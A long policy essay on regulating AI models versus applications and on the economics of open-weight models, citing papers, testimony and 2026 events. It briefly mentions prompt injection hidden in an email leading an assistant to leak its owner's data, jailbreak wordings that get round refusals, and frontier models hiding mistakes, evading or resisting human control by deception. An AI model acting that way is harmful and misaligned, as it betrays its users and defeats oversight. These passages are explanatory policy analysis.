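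Britain came closest to adopting the whole approach. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published that March, promised to focus on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". As an example, it compared a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same chatbot giving medical advice. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors:

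- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- ways for people to contest decisions and obtain redress

The principles would have no legal force at first, though ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later if necessary. The UK government did not plan to create a new AI regulator. It knew that this could leave gaps, because AI cuts across regulators' remits, and businesses had complained of a patchwork of rules. It planned a central team to monitor existing and new risks across the economy. Although the government was committed to regulating uses, by the time it responded to the consultation on the paper it had also set up an AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models directly.

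### Why a model can't tell a good use from a bad one

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most careful argument for the first two premises. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) deals mainly with misuse. Its clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a project deadline, with the malicious content only in the linked page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing ordinary work emails too.

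The criminal in this example hasn't broken through any safeguard. Better training would not help, because the request doesn't contain the information that would reveal the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem with biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. They also see it with propaganda, and cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never stated a falsehood could still help a propagandist by writing accurate summaries, to which the propagandist would add misleading context.

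They conclude that society should put its main defences where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Peter Hallinan, who led responsible AI at Amazon's cloud division, similarly said on the World Economic Forum panel that he could judge whether a model was safe enough for a narrow use, but not for every possible use. He considered even face recognition too broad a category, because searching for a missing child and supervising an online exam need different settings and tests.

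Narayanan and Kapoor allow several exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The same goes for memorised copyrighted text. They also think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because a model can't verify that the person shown has consented and refusing does fairly little harm. They apply their argument less strongly to accidents and bias. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024), argues that blanket statements don't help. O'Keefe thinks some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that it takes skill to decide which. Given Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

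The phishing argument also applies more to refusals than to tests. A model can't detect every bad purpose, but its developer or an outside body can still test what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor want such testing, preferably led by third parties, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would also require anyone who hosts an open or closed model for others to monitor and report misuse. They think developers ought to bear some of the costs that misuse imposes on society, but say the law has no good way to make them do so.

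### Where a model differs from a motor

Comparing a foundation model to a motor is fair for much of what companies do with AI. A motor manufacturer can't foresee every machine its motors will be used in, and a model's maker can't foresee every product built on the model, such as a hospital triage tool. Most products built on these models will be harmless.

However, the United States and the EU do set minimum efficiency standards for many electric motors, because wasted power matters in any machine. Regulating a component makes sense if it carries an important property from one product to the next. The question is whether models have dangerous properties of this kind.

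McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two traditions of assessing AI safety. Safety engineers usually judge a system in its setting. For a self-driving car, they consider the road layout, speed limits and weather. People who study the most capable AI models look for hazards that aren't tied to one setting, such as a model's ability to escape human control or explain how to make a bomb.

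Expertise is one such property. A model might help someone in a bioweapons laboratory who doesn't know what to put in a centrifuge, while the motor that turns the centrifuge can't. How much a model helps depends on its knowledge and skill, which vary from model to model and which a developer can test before any application exists. Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the information is available elsewhere and that the practical work is the real obstacle. If they are right, the test should find little extra danger, but expecting a good result is not a reason to skip the test.

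The comparison also depends on there being a manufacturer between the technology and the user. A company designs and sells a blender, and a regulator can inspect that company. But a person can put a general-purpose model to a new use by typing one sentence, without any company making a product for that use. Ng can answer that a commercial chat service is itself an application with enormous reach, but that answer doesn't cover someone running downloaded weights at home.

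*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools with the power to act on their own, possibly in place of people. Howard's description of a model as a function that only calculates numbers is still accurate, but a fairly simple program can feed those numbers into a web browser or a bank's payment system, where they determine what happens next. If training has left the model inclined to ignore instructions or hide mistakes, the fault may appear in every agent built on it. Each deployer could look for the fault separately, but the developer is better placed to find and correct it.

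Defenders of application rules can argue that someone still has to connect an agent to the browser or the payment system, and that the law should regulate that person. Howard's proposed declarations for sensitive infrastructure would do this. On the World Economic Forum panel, Google's Pilar Manchón agreed that the law should regulate applications, but worried that it always comes late and that there would be millions of uses with no precedent. Ng's response didn't explain how legislators could keep up with these uses. He sympathised, but feared that people were using the difficulty of good regulation as an excuse for bad regulation.

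### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since turned their argument into a general policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they proposed resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, meaning that society should prepare to withstand them. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) continues the case. It calls attempts to stop the spread of powerful AI brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. Resilience depends on heavy investment in those defences, and the paper admits that governments have been reluctant to pay for them. Without that investment, it warns, governments may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

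The hardest test of Ng's position came that spring with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was much better than earlier ones at finding security flaws in software. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cited Mythos as proof that the government should assess frontier models before release. The group also wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in regulated uses, and saw no need to choose between the two approaches.

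President Trump's executive order on AI was milder, setting up a framework for companies to share their models with the government voluntarily. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, praised it for rejecting licences and approval before release. Ng called it a reasonable compromise in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a June 2026 letter in his newsletter The Batch. He still expected better tools for finding flaws to favour defenders eventually, but saw "a legitimate risk" that attackers might meanwhile exploit flaws that defenders had lacked the resources to fix. He had described the same mismatch in 2023 with the example of the regional bank.

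Later that month, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng said that some of the limits Anthropic had placed on a related model, Claude Fable 5, seemed well justified, including those on hacking and biological weapons. He opposed the export controls the US government then placed on it. So he now accepts that some protections belong in the model and that governments may reasonably want to look at it before the public does, but he still opposes making this compulsory. As a warning, he pointed to the American states that require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair.

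In September 2026, Ng was still calling warnings of human extinction from AI "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. He wanted the industry to work on practical engineering problems, including better testing and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Other opponents of a slowdown in AI development were more sceptical of new laws of any kind. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, described safety as a problem for engineers rather than lawyers, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that competition and liability already gave companies enough reason to be careful.

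## The case for regulating the models themselves

People who want rules on models usually want rules on applications as well. They accept that a triage tool and a loan-approval program need different laws. But they think some dangers arise in training, before anyone knows what the applications will be, and that only the developer can deal with them. Two groups made this case in 2023. One feared that a future model would help someone make a weapon or would escape human control. The other worried that companies were already selling models that were biased and leaked data.

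### Frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out the first case. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have been among the first firms affected by its proposals. Not all the authors endorsed every claim.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples are letting a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control by deception. An ability counts as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely. This partly answers Ng's point that much dangerous information is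 available elsewhere, since a model that only repeated such information would not qualify.

The word "could" matters because many of the proposed duties would begin before anyone had tested the finished model. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model in use in mid-2023 had such abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. They left out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. For example, researchers once set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it proposed more than 40,000 molecules, some of them known chemical weapons. They would regulate such programs with more targeted laws, partly because the developer of a narrow, dangerous model usually knows what it is for.

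The developer of a general-purpose model may not know everything it can do. As developers add computing power and data, a model's average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Language models have made such jumps in arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers think the jumps are an illusion produced by scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Even a skill that grows smoothly can surprise a developer who wasn't measuring it. Users also find new abilities after release by fine-tuning a model, connecting it to other software or asking it to reason step by step. A law that covers only a list of sensitive uses may therefore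 miss a danger that nobody knew about when lawmakers wrote the list.

Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem. Their second problem, the deployment safety problem, is that developers can't reliably control a model once people are using it. Users find wordings that get round a model's refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out its owner's private data. Anderljung and colleagues also concede that harm often depends on a context the developer can't see, a point Narayanan and Kapoor later stressed. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, while Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should find out before release how much damage a failure could do, and keep checking afterwards. The two conclusions are compatible, since what a model can do when its refusals fail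 matters more if those refusals are unreliable.

The proliferation problem arises because running an advanced model is vastly cheaper than training one, which cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023. Far more people can therefore misuse such a model than can build it. Models spread when developers publish them, thieves steal them or competitors reproduce them. LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week of Meta announcing the model. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

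Each problem makes the others worse. Suppose a company publishes a model after careful tests, and six months later a user finds that the model, given the right tools, can plan an attack on a power grid. By then the company can't withdraw the copies, and some may belong to criminals or hostile governments, whom no rule on applications will restrain.

### Standards, visibility and enforcement

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation. The first is a set of safety standards, which developers would work out with academics, consumer representatives and other outside experts. Developers and independent experts would both test each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what people intend. The results would determine how the developer could release it, roughly as follows.

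| Result of the tests | Example | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release it without extra limits |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Release it with close monitoring, perhaps for a year |
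| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with identity checks, banned uses and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withhold it, guard it against theft and consider deleting it |

Developers would repeat a lighter version of the tests regularly, for example every three months, in case users had found ways to make the model more capable.

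The second building block is visibility, which means regulators know enough about what developers are doing. Governments could require reports, commission audits and protect employees who disclose safety problems. The third is enforcement. The authors expected voluntary certification to help but not to be enough. A supervisory authority could publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them or, in the worst cases, bar them from the market.

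The strictest option is to require a licence. A company might need one to release a frontier model widely, as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It might also need one to develop the model, because someone could steal the model before release, and its developer's internal use alone can have large effects. There are precedents for regulating development. American law requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

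They admitted that their definition was too vague for a statute, and they disagreed among themselves about how to fix it. They also warned that the rules might slow useful innovation, drive companies abroad, concentrate power in the licensed firms, or give governments a power they could abuse, and that the industry might capture its regulator. The plan depends on advanced models remaining expensive to train. They would put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks if millions of people could make such a model. That is close to what Howard and Narayanan recommend.

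In 2023 there was no robust set of tests for dangerous abilities, and the paper admits that nobody can test a foundation model for everything it might do. A licence that depends on passing tests is only as reliable as those tests. This is a reason to begin with reporting and research into testing, and the paper itself warns against rushing into stricter measures.

### Flaws that pass down the supply chain

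Three months earlier, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion without mentioning weapons or loss of control. The brief urged the EU not to exempt the developers of general-purpose models from the AI Act. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, led the work with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Solaiman of Hugging Face was a co-author. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 people and organisations that signed in support.

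Supporters of regulating models argue that developers are better able to find and fix faults than the companies that build on their models. General-purpose models have produced hate speech and revealed phone numbers and medical documents from their training data. They can also carry the biases of that data into every product built on them, including software that screens job applicants. The companies building those products usually can't examine the training data or learn what the developer failed to test, but the developer can do both. A law that covers only applications would let the developer profit from a product without being held responsible for flaws its decisions caused.

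The AI Now Institute's summary goes further, stating that these risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". That is too strong, because the medical software firm in the earlier example could test whether its triage tool ranks elderly patients too low, and correct some of the errors with further training. It could also block any output that looks like a phone number. But these fixes wouldn't address the cause of the problems. The firm couldn't tell what else the model had memorised, and every other firm using the model would have to do the same work.

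The brief particularly criticized an exception in the Council's draft that would have let developers avoid their duties by stating in the instructions that nobody should use the model for high-risk purposes, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. The brief compared this to online privacy notices, which seldom succeed in telling people how companies use their data. It also called for deployers to remain accountable for the setting in which they use a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibilities similarly, noting that model developers generally have more technical expertise while deployers understand the context better.

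Long supply chains can also leave nobody responsible. Courts usually limit liability to harms that a defendant could have foreseen. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), this limit is manageable when a system is built for one purpose, from the choice of data to the finished product, because everyone involved knows roughly what could go wrong. With a general-purpose model, the developer may not foresee how a deployer will use it, and the deployer may not foresee flaws that originate in the model.

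Anderljung and colleagues would regulate a small number of exceptionally capable models. The AI Now brief doesn't propose licences, but its rules would cover any model that people can adapt to many tasks, including fairly mundane statistical models that predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. Both groups still want developers to examine their models before release and outsiders to check the work, and both doubt that companies further down the supply chain can make up for a developer's neglect. *Frontier AI Regulation* also makes a version of the supply-chain argument, suggesting that dealing with problems early would help small companies build on a model with confidence. Someone who finds talk of catastrophe far-fetched, as Ng does, still has to answer the argument from everyday harm.

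### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Both cases rely on the idea, from the economics of accident law, that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI, following the economist Steven Shavell, and adds that several parties may each need to bear some liability if each can reduce the harm.

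Suppose a developer supplies a model to 1,000 companies, and the model sometimes reveals private information that it memorised in training. If nobody acts, the leaks do $20,000 of harm through each company's product, or $20 million in total. The developer could prevent 95% of the harm by spending $2 million to clean the data and retrain the model. If each company instead spent $10,000 on a filter, they would spend $10 million in total and prevent only 80% of the harm, because each company has to guess what the model might reveal.

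| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Each of the 1,000 deployers | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| The developer | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |

If the law made only the deployers liable, they would probably buy the filters, each spending $10,000 to avoid $16,000 of harm. None would spend $2 million on a proper repair. In theory, all 1,000 companies could pay the developer $2,000 each to do it, or the developer could do it unasked and raise its prices. But that many companies would struggle to organise a joint payment, and they can't see whether the data are clean, so they have little reason to pay more to a developer that says they are clean.

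The result depends on how many companies use the model. With these figures, filters are cheaper if there are 153 deployers or fewer. The result also depends on the flaw. Suppose each company instead needs to check whether its product suits its own customers. Each might do this for $10,000, while the developer might spend $50,000 per company because it would have to learn about 1,000 unfamiliar businesses. The duty should then fall on the deployers. The principle therefore supports rules on models for flaws that many products share, and rules on applications for flaws that depend on the setting.

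*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that found developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. This can change when a model is open. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that when a company adapts an open model for a particular purpose, liability should fall first on that company. This is reasonable if the developer has published enough about the data for the company to find flaws, but most open-weight developers don't currently publish that much.

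A rule on deployers alone can even make products less safe, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows with a mathematical model. In the model, a developer first invests in a technology's safety, then a specialist company adds to it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In a simple version with equal costs and an equal revenue split, each contributes 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.50. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference to sell the product at all. Safety falls to 0.49, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit.

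If the law instead requires the developer to reach 0.50 and the specialist to bring the total to 1.00, safety doubles and both earn a third more than they did without regulation. Each gains from the other's investment, but without the law neither could trust the other to make it. The harmful effect occurs only when the standard for specialists is below the level they would have reached anyway, so it doesn't count against strict rules on applications. The economic model also represents safety as a single quantity that either company can supply and a regulator can measure. In practice, one company's safety work often can't fully replace the other's. If the specialist can't repair what the developer neglected, a rule on specialists alone would work worse than these figures suggest.

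### Uses that nobody can list

Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology heard both sides on 5 December 2023 while studying a proposed AI law (*Evidence Number 101*, 2023). Adrian Schauer, who runs a home-care software company, wanted the law to apply in the field where people use a model. He feared that a rule written to stop biased policing could do damage in healthcare or self-driving cars if it applied to the underlying technology.

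Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, replied that nobody could count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, because people might use it in healthcare one day and in space exploration or software engineering the next. He called regulating such a model one use at a time a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He said the most extreme risks come from the model itself. He had told the committee earlier that these included helping to design biological weapons, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and resisting human control.

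Harris wanted application rules for "other things" and described the two approaches as deeply complementary. He didn't say what those things were, but the committee had just been discussing biased policing and hiring, where the harm depends on a particular institution and its decisions.

His argument works well against laws that list high-risk uses in advance, as the EU's does, but less well against laws that apply to any use, such as fraud laws, which don't have to list every way of committing fraud. Such laws mostly apply after the harm is done, however, which is too late in the case of a pandemic. The argument is therefore strongest for the extreme risks, which is how Harris used it.

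Harris proposed a stricter rule than anything in *Frontier AI Regulation*. He would forbid developers to build a model above a certain level of computing power until they could prove it would lack certain dangerous abilities. Developers would find this standard difficult to meet if, as he also told the committee, no one can predict what abilities a larger model will have. When a member asked about this, he said he did not mean a blanket ban and hoped the rule would push companies to develop a science of predicting those abilities.

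### Can a model do harm before anyone uses it?

Howard is right that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it, but someone may still need to ensure safety during development, because the law also has to consider when the harm can be prevented. In the example of the leaking model, the private information hurts nobody until a product reveals it, but it is easiest to remove before training. Requiring its removal then doesn't imply that training itself is harmful.

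He argued more convincingly that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model. This is a serious problem for Harris's demand for proof, but less of one for Anderljung and colleagues, who ask developers to look for severe dangers and respond to what they find.

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, refined his position by distinguishing between releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, and deploying it, which means running it in a system, such as ChatGPT or an API, that can affect something. He proposed that California's SB 1047 cover only deployment, including deployment within a company. He accepted that a model connected to outside systems during training could do harm, and would treat such a connection as deployment. He was willing to keep the bill's computing threshold if it applied to systems.

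The distinction matters little for closed models, since OpenAI would have to test GPT-4o before offering it through an API whether the law called it a model or a deployed system. The remaining disagreement is about open models, because under Howard's rule a company could publish the weights of a very capable model without testing it, as long as it never ran a service of its own. He considers this safe because the law would still cover whoever deployed the model. Supporters of model rules answer that publication is the developer's last chance to act, and that regulators may be unable to find the person who deploys the model.

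Howard also doubts that tests of a released model would mean much, because others can change it so easily. He describes a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that outside developers fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. The original said that Taiwan had never been a country, and the new version called it a sovereign state. This is a good reason not to rely on tests of what a model refuses to say, but a weaker objection to testing its underlying knowledge and skill. By Howard's account, more than 99% of the computation usually goes into the base model, which the developer can test before publishing anything.

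## The case for open models as a public good

Defenders of open models see publishing weights as a lasting benefit to everyone who might use them. They often call open models a public good, a term with a precise meaning in economics.

### How public is a published model?

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from using it. Street lighting is both, because one pedestrian doesn't use up the light and the town can't switch off the lamps only for people who haven't paid. A closed model is excludable, because its developer can charge for access or refuse it.

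Published weights do well on both tests. Any number of people can copy the file, and the developer can't take the copies back. Licences do exclude some users, at least on paper. One example is the licence for Kimi K3, a very large model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. A business that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

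But the file does nothing until a computer runs it, and computing power is a private good. A data centre can serve only so many people at once, and its owner can turn customers away. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at about four bits each. The weights therefore take up at least 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cited a Reuters report that most users were unlikely to run the model themselves because the hardware costs so much. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), recounts that the company stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the launch because it couldn't serve them all.

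For this reason Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, classify the most capable open models as "impure" public goods. They compare them to a library with free books but a catalogue so vast that readers have to hire a private guide. The comparison suits K3 better than small models. The median open model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million weights, according to Hugging Face (2026), and a model of that size fits easily on a laptop. People can also rent access to a large model. Any company with the right servers can offer an open model, subject to its licence, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

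### What openness is supposed to provide

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023 as governments prepared to meet at Bletchley, argued for investing in openness because it would let independent researchers study what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, help the public and regulators hold developers to account, and make it easier for new companies to enter the field. The signatories, eventually 1,821 of them, accepted that people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers may deploy them, but answered that closed technology has the same problems and that public scrutiny tends to make technology safer.

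Ng, LeCun and Narayanan signed the statement, as did Mistral's Arthur Mensch and France's digital minister. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute also signed, though she had led the call that spring for legal duties on every developer of general-purpose models. The statement acknowledged that its supporters disagreed about how to release and manage open models, so a person could sign it and still want rules on models.

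The benefit of open models to research is fairly clear. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers studying a closed model through an API often can't tell which version they are using or whether it behaves the same way in the company's products. The company can also withdraw access. With the weights, researchers can examine the model's internal workings, and others can repeat their experiments on an identical copy years later.

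Businesses care more about control. The software company SmartBear is considering open models partly because a closed supplier might one day launch a competing product, according to Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built an internal chat tool on open models and never lets customer data into outside closed ones, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Financial Times reporting. A closed supplier can also refuse a legitimate request, as happened to Hugging Face that July, when it had to turn to a Chinese open model for help analysing a break-in.

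Open weights also let people adapt a model to a field or language that its developer neglected. According to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the legal AI firm Harvey built its first in-house model on K3. Tan and colleagues list open models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian that European teams trained mainly on publicly funded computers. These language models depended on that funding, so they support the case for public funding at least as much as the case for letting companies publish weights.

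Governments also have reason to want open models because they can run them on domestic computers and under their own laws. South Korea named five organisations in 2025 to build competitive national models, and Hugging Face describes similar aims in Switzerland and the EU. A country that adopts another country's open model becomes only partly independent, because a foreign government can't switch off the copy it has but can stop it from getting the next version. That matters because models age quickly. Hugging Face reports that developers' interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average.

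### The open letter of July 2026

K3 made these general arguments politically urgent in the United States. When Moonshot launched the model as an online service on 16 July 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July.

Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List the year before, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation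 would hold back innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea of restrictions.

A few days later the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation, meaning that it had trained its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for companies that did this. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration was defending open models in general at the same time.

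The technology industry responded on 24 July with a letter to policymakers, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organisations initially signed. It mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The signatories wrote mostly about the economy, whereas Mozilla's had written mostly about safety and accountability. They argued that open weights let firms avoid paying top prices for routine tasks, keep control of their data and change suppliers, and that the resulting competition among models would spread the gains from AI more widely.

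The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and others can modify the model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. They opposed a ban, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too and that closed models can also be breached or misused. They asked instead for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is an awkward standard for open weights because nobody can withdraw them after release.

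Many more companies joined over the following days, and by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX as signatories, along with Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. Anthropic did not sign, and replied that it had never sought a ban but wanted stronger protection against misuse and distillation.

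Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Most signatories stand to gain when models become cheaper and more plentiful.

| Business | Examples among the signatories | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Anyone who runs a model needs hardware |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Customers rent computers to run open models |
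| Products built on models | Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow | Cheap models lower their costs |
| Publishing models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Restrictions could stop their releases |
| Selling closed models | OpenAI, Google | Both also publish smaller open models that bring in users |

The letter asked the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. It didn't discuss who should pay to train the models, and nobody who signed it promised to publish a particular model. The letter didn't settle the argument in Washington. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted an observer who said that restrictions on using Chinese models were still under negotiation.

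### Putting a price on something free

The letter's signatories pointed to open-source software as a model for AI, and economists have tried to measure its value. The usual method, multiplying price by quantity, gives zero for a free product, so *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates what the software would cost to replace. The study used one dataset of the open-source code inside companies' products and another of the code that runs on companies' websites, according to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*.

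*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) estimates that rewriting all the widely used open source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. It puts the total at $8.8 trillion, with a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, if every company had to write its own version of the packages it used. The second estimate is about 2,100 times the first because so many companies use the same code, a practical example of non-rivalry.

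The $8.8 trillion figure is therefore better evidence of how widely companies share software than of what they would lose without it. If a free package disappeared, someone would probably write a replacement and sell it to thousands of firms, as commercial software companies already do. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning the value of open source software*, called the study fundamentally flawed and noted that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, had sponsored it.

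Estimates for AI models are scarcer. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. It handled just under 1% of the market for running language models. Between May and September 2025, about 80% of its traffic, measured in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), went to closed models. A million tokens cost an average of $1.86 from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one (Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). On release, open models reached about 90% of closed models' test scores, and they usually caught up within 13 weeks.

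Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which a user had chosen a closed model although a cheaper open one scored higher. In a simulation, they moved all this use to the better open models, which cut average prices by more than 70%. Applying that cut to the whole market gave a saving of $24.8 billion in 2025. They also simulated moving existing users of open models to closed ones, and estimated that these users were already saving a much smaller amount, between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

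The $24.8 billion is what companies might have saved, so it is a poor measure of what open models had contributed by then. It leaves out the cost of switching, and customers may reasonably pay more for a service that is reliable or has a provider they can hold responsible. The study also omits potentially large benefits, including those from models that people run on their own machines and products that companies build by fine-tuning. Nagle is the Linux Foundation's chief economist and a researcher at MIT.

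Use has changed a good deal since then, though the size of the change depends on whom one counts.

| Who was counted | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers using OpenRouter | Share of tokens going to closed models from the four leading US laboratories | 62% (January 2026) | 23% (July 2026) |
| Developers using Vercel's similar service | Share of tokens going to open-weight models | 7% (December 2025) | 56% (August 2026) |
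| 400 decision-makers at US companies | Open models' share | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) |

The OpenRouter figures come from Taboga and the Vercel ones from Infostart. The survey of companies, commissioned by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, is described in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a news report from the Chinese outlet 观察者网. Developers who use a service like OpenRouter can switch models with little effort, so they probably moved sooner than most companies. An executive at the consultancy PwC told Kulp in August that clients were asking about open models but weren't yet using them at scale. Use of closed models has grown too. The four laboratories' weekly traffic on OpenRouter nearly tripled over those six months, while total traffic grew almost eightfold.

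Price is an important reason for the change. In the Menlo survey, open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, according to Infostart, and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models. At the survey's average prices, 45 billion tokens would cost roughly $5,900 a day on open models and $31,500 on closed ones.

Comparing prices per token can exaggerate the savings, because some models need more tokens for the same job. K3's price per token was half of GPT-5.6 Sol's or a little more, but running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of 29%. Cheaper models may also do worse work. When *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions, the open model GLM-5 scored 0.322 at a total cost of $2.07, and Anthropic's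 Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 for $20.68. A hospital might well pay ten times as much for that difference, but a company sorting its email probably wouldn't. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that firms running an open model themselves also pay for hardware, engineers and testing.

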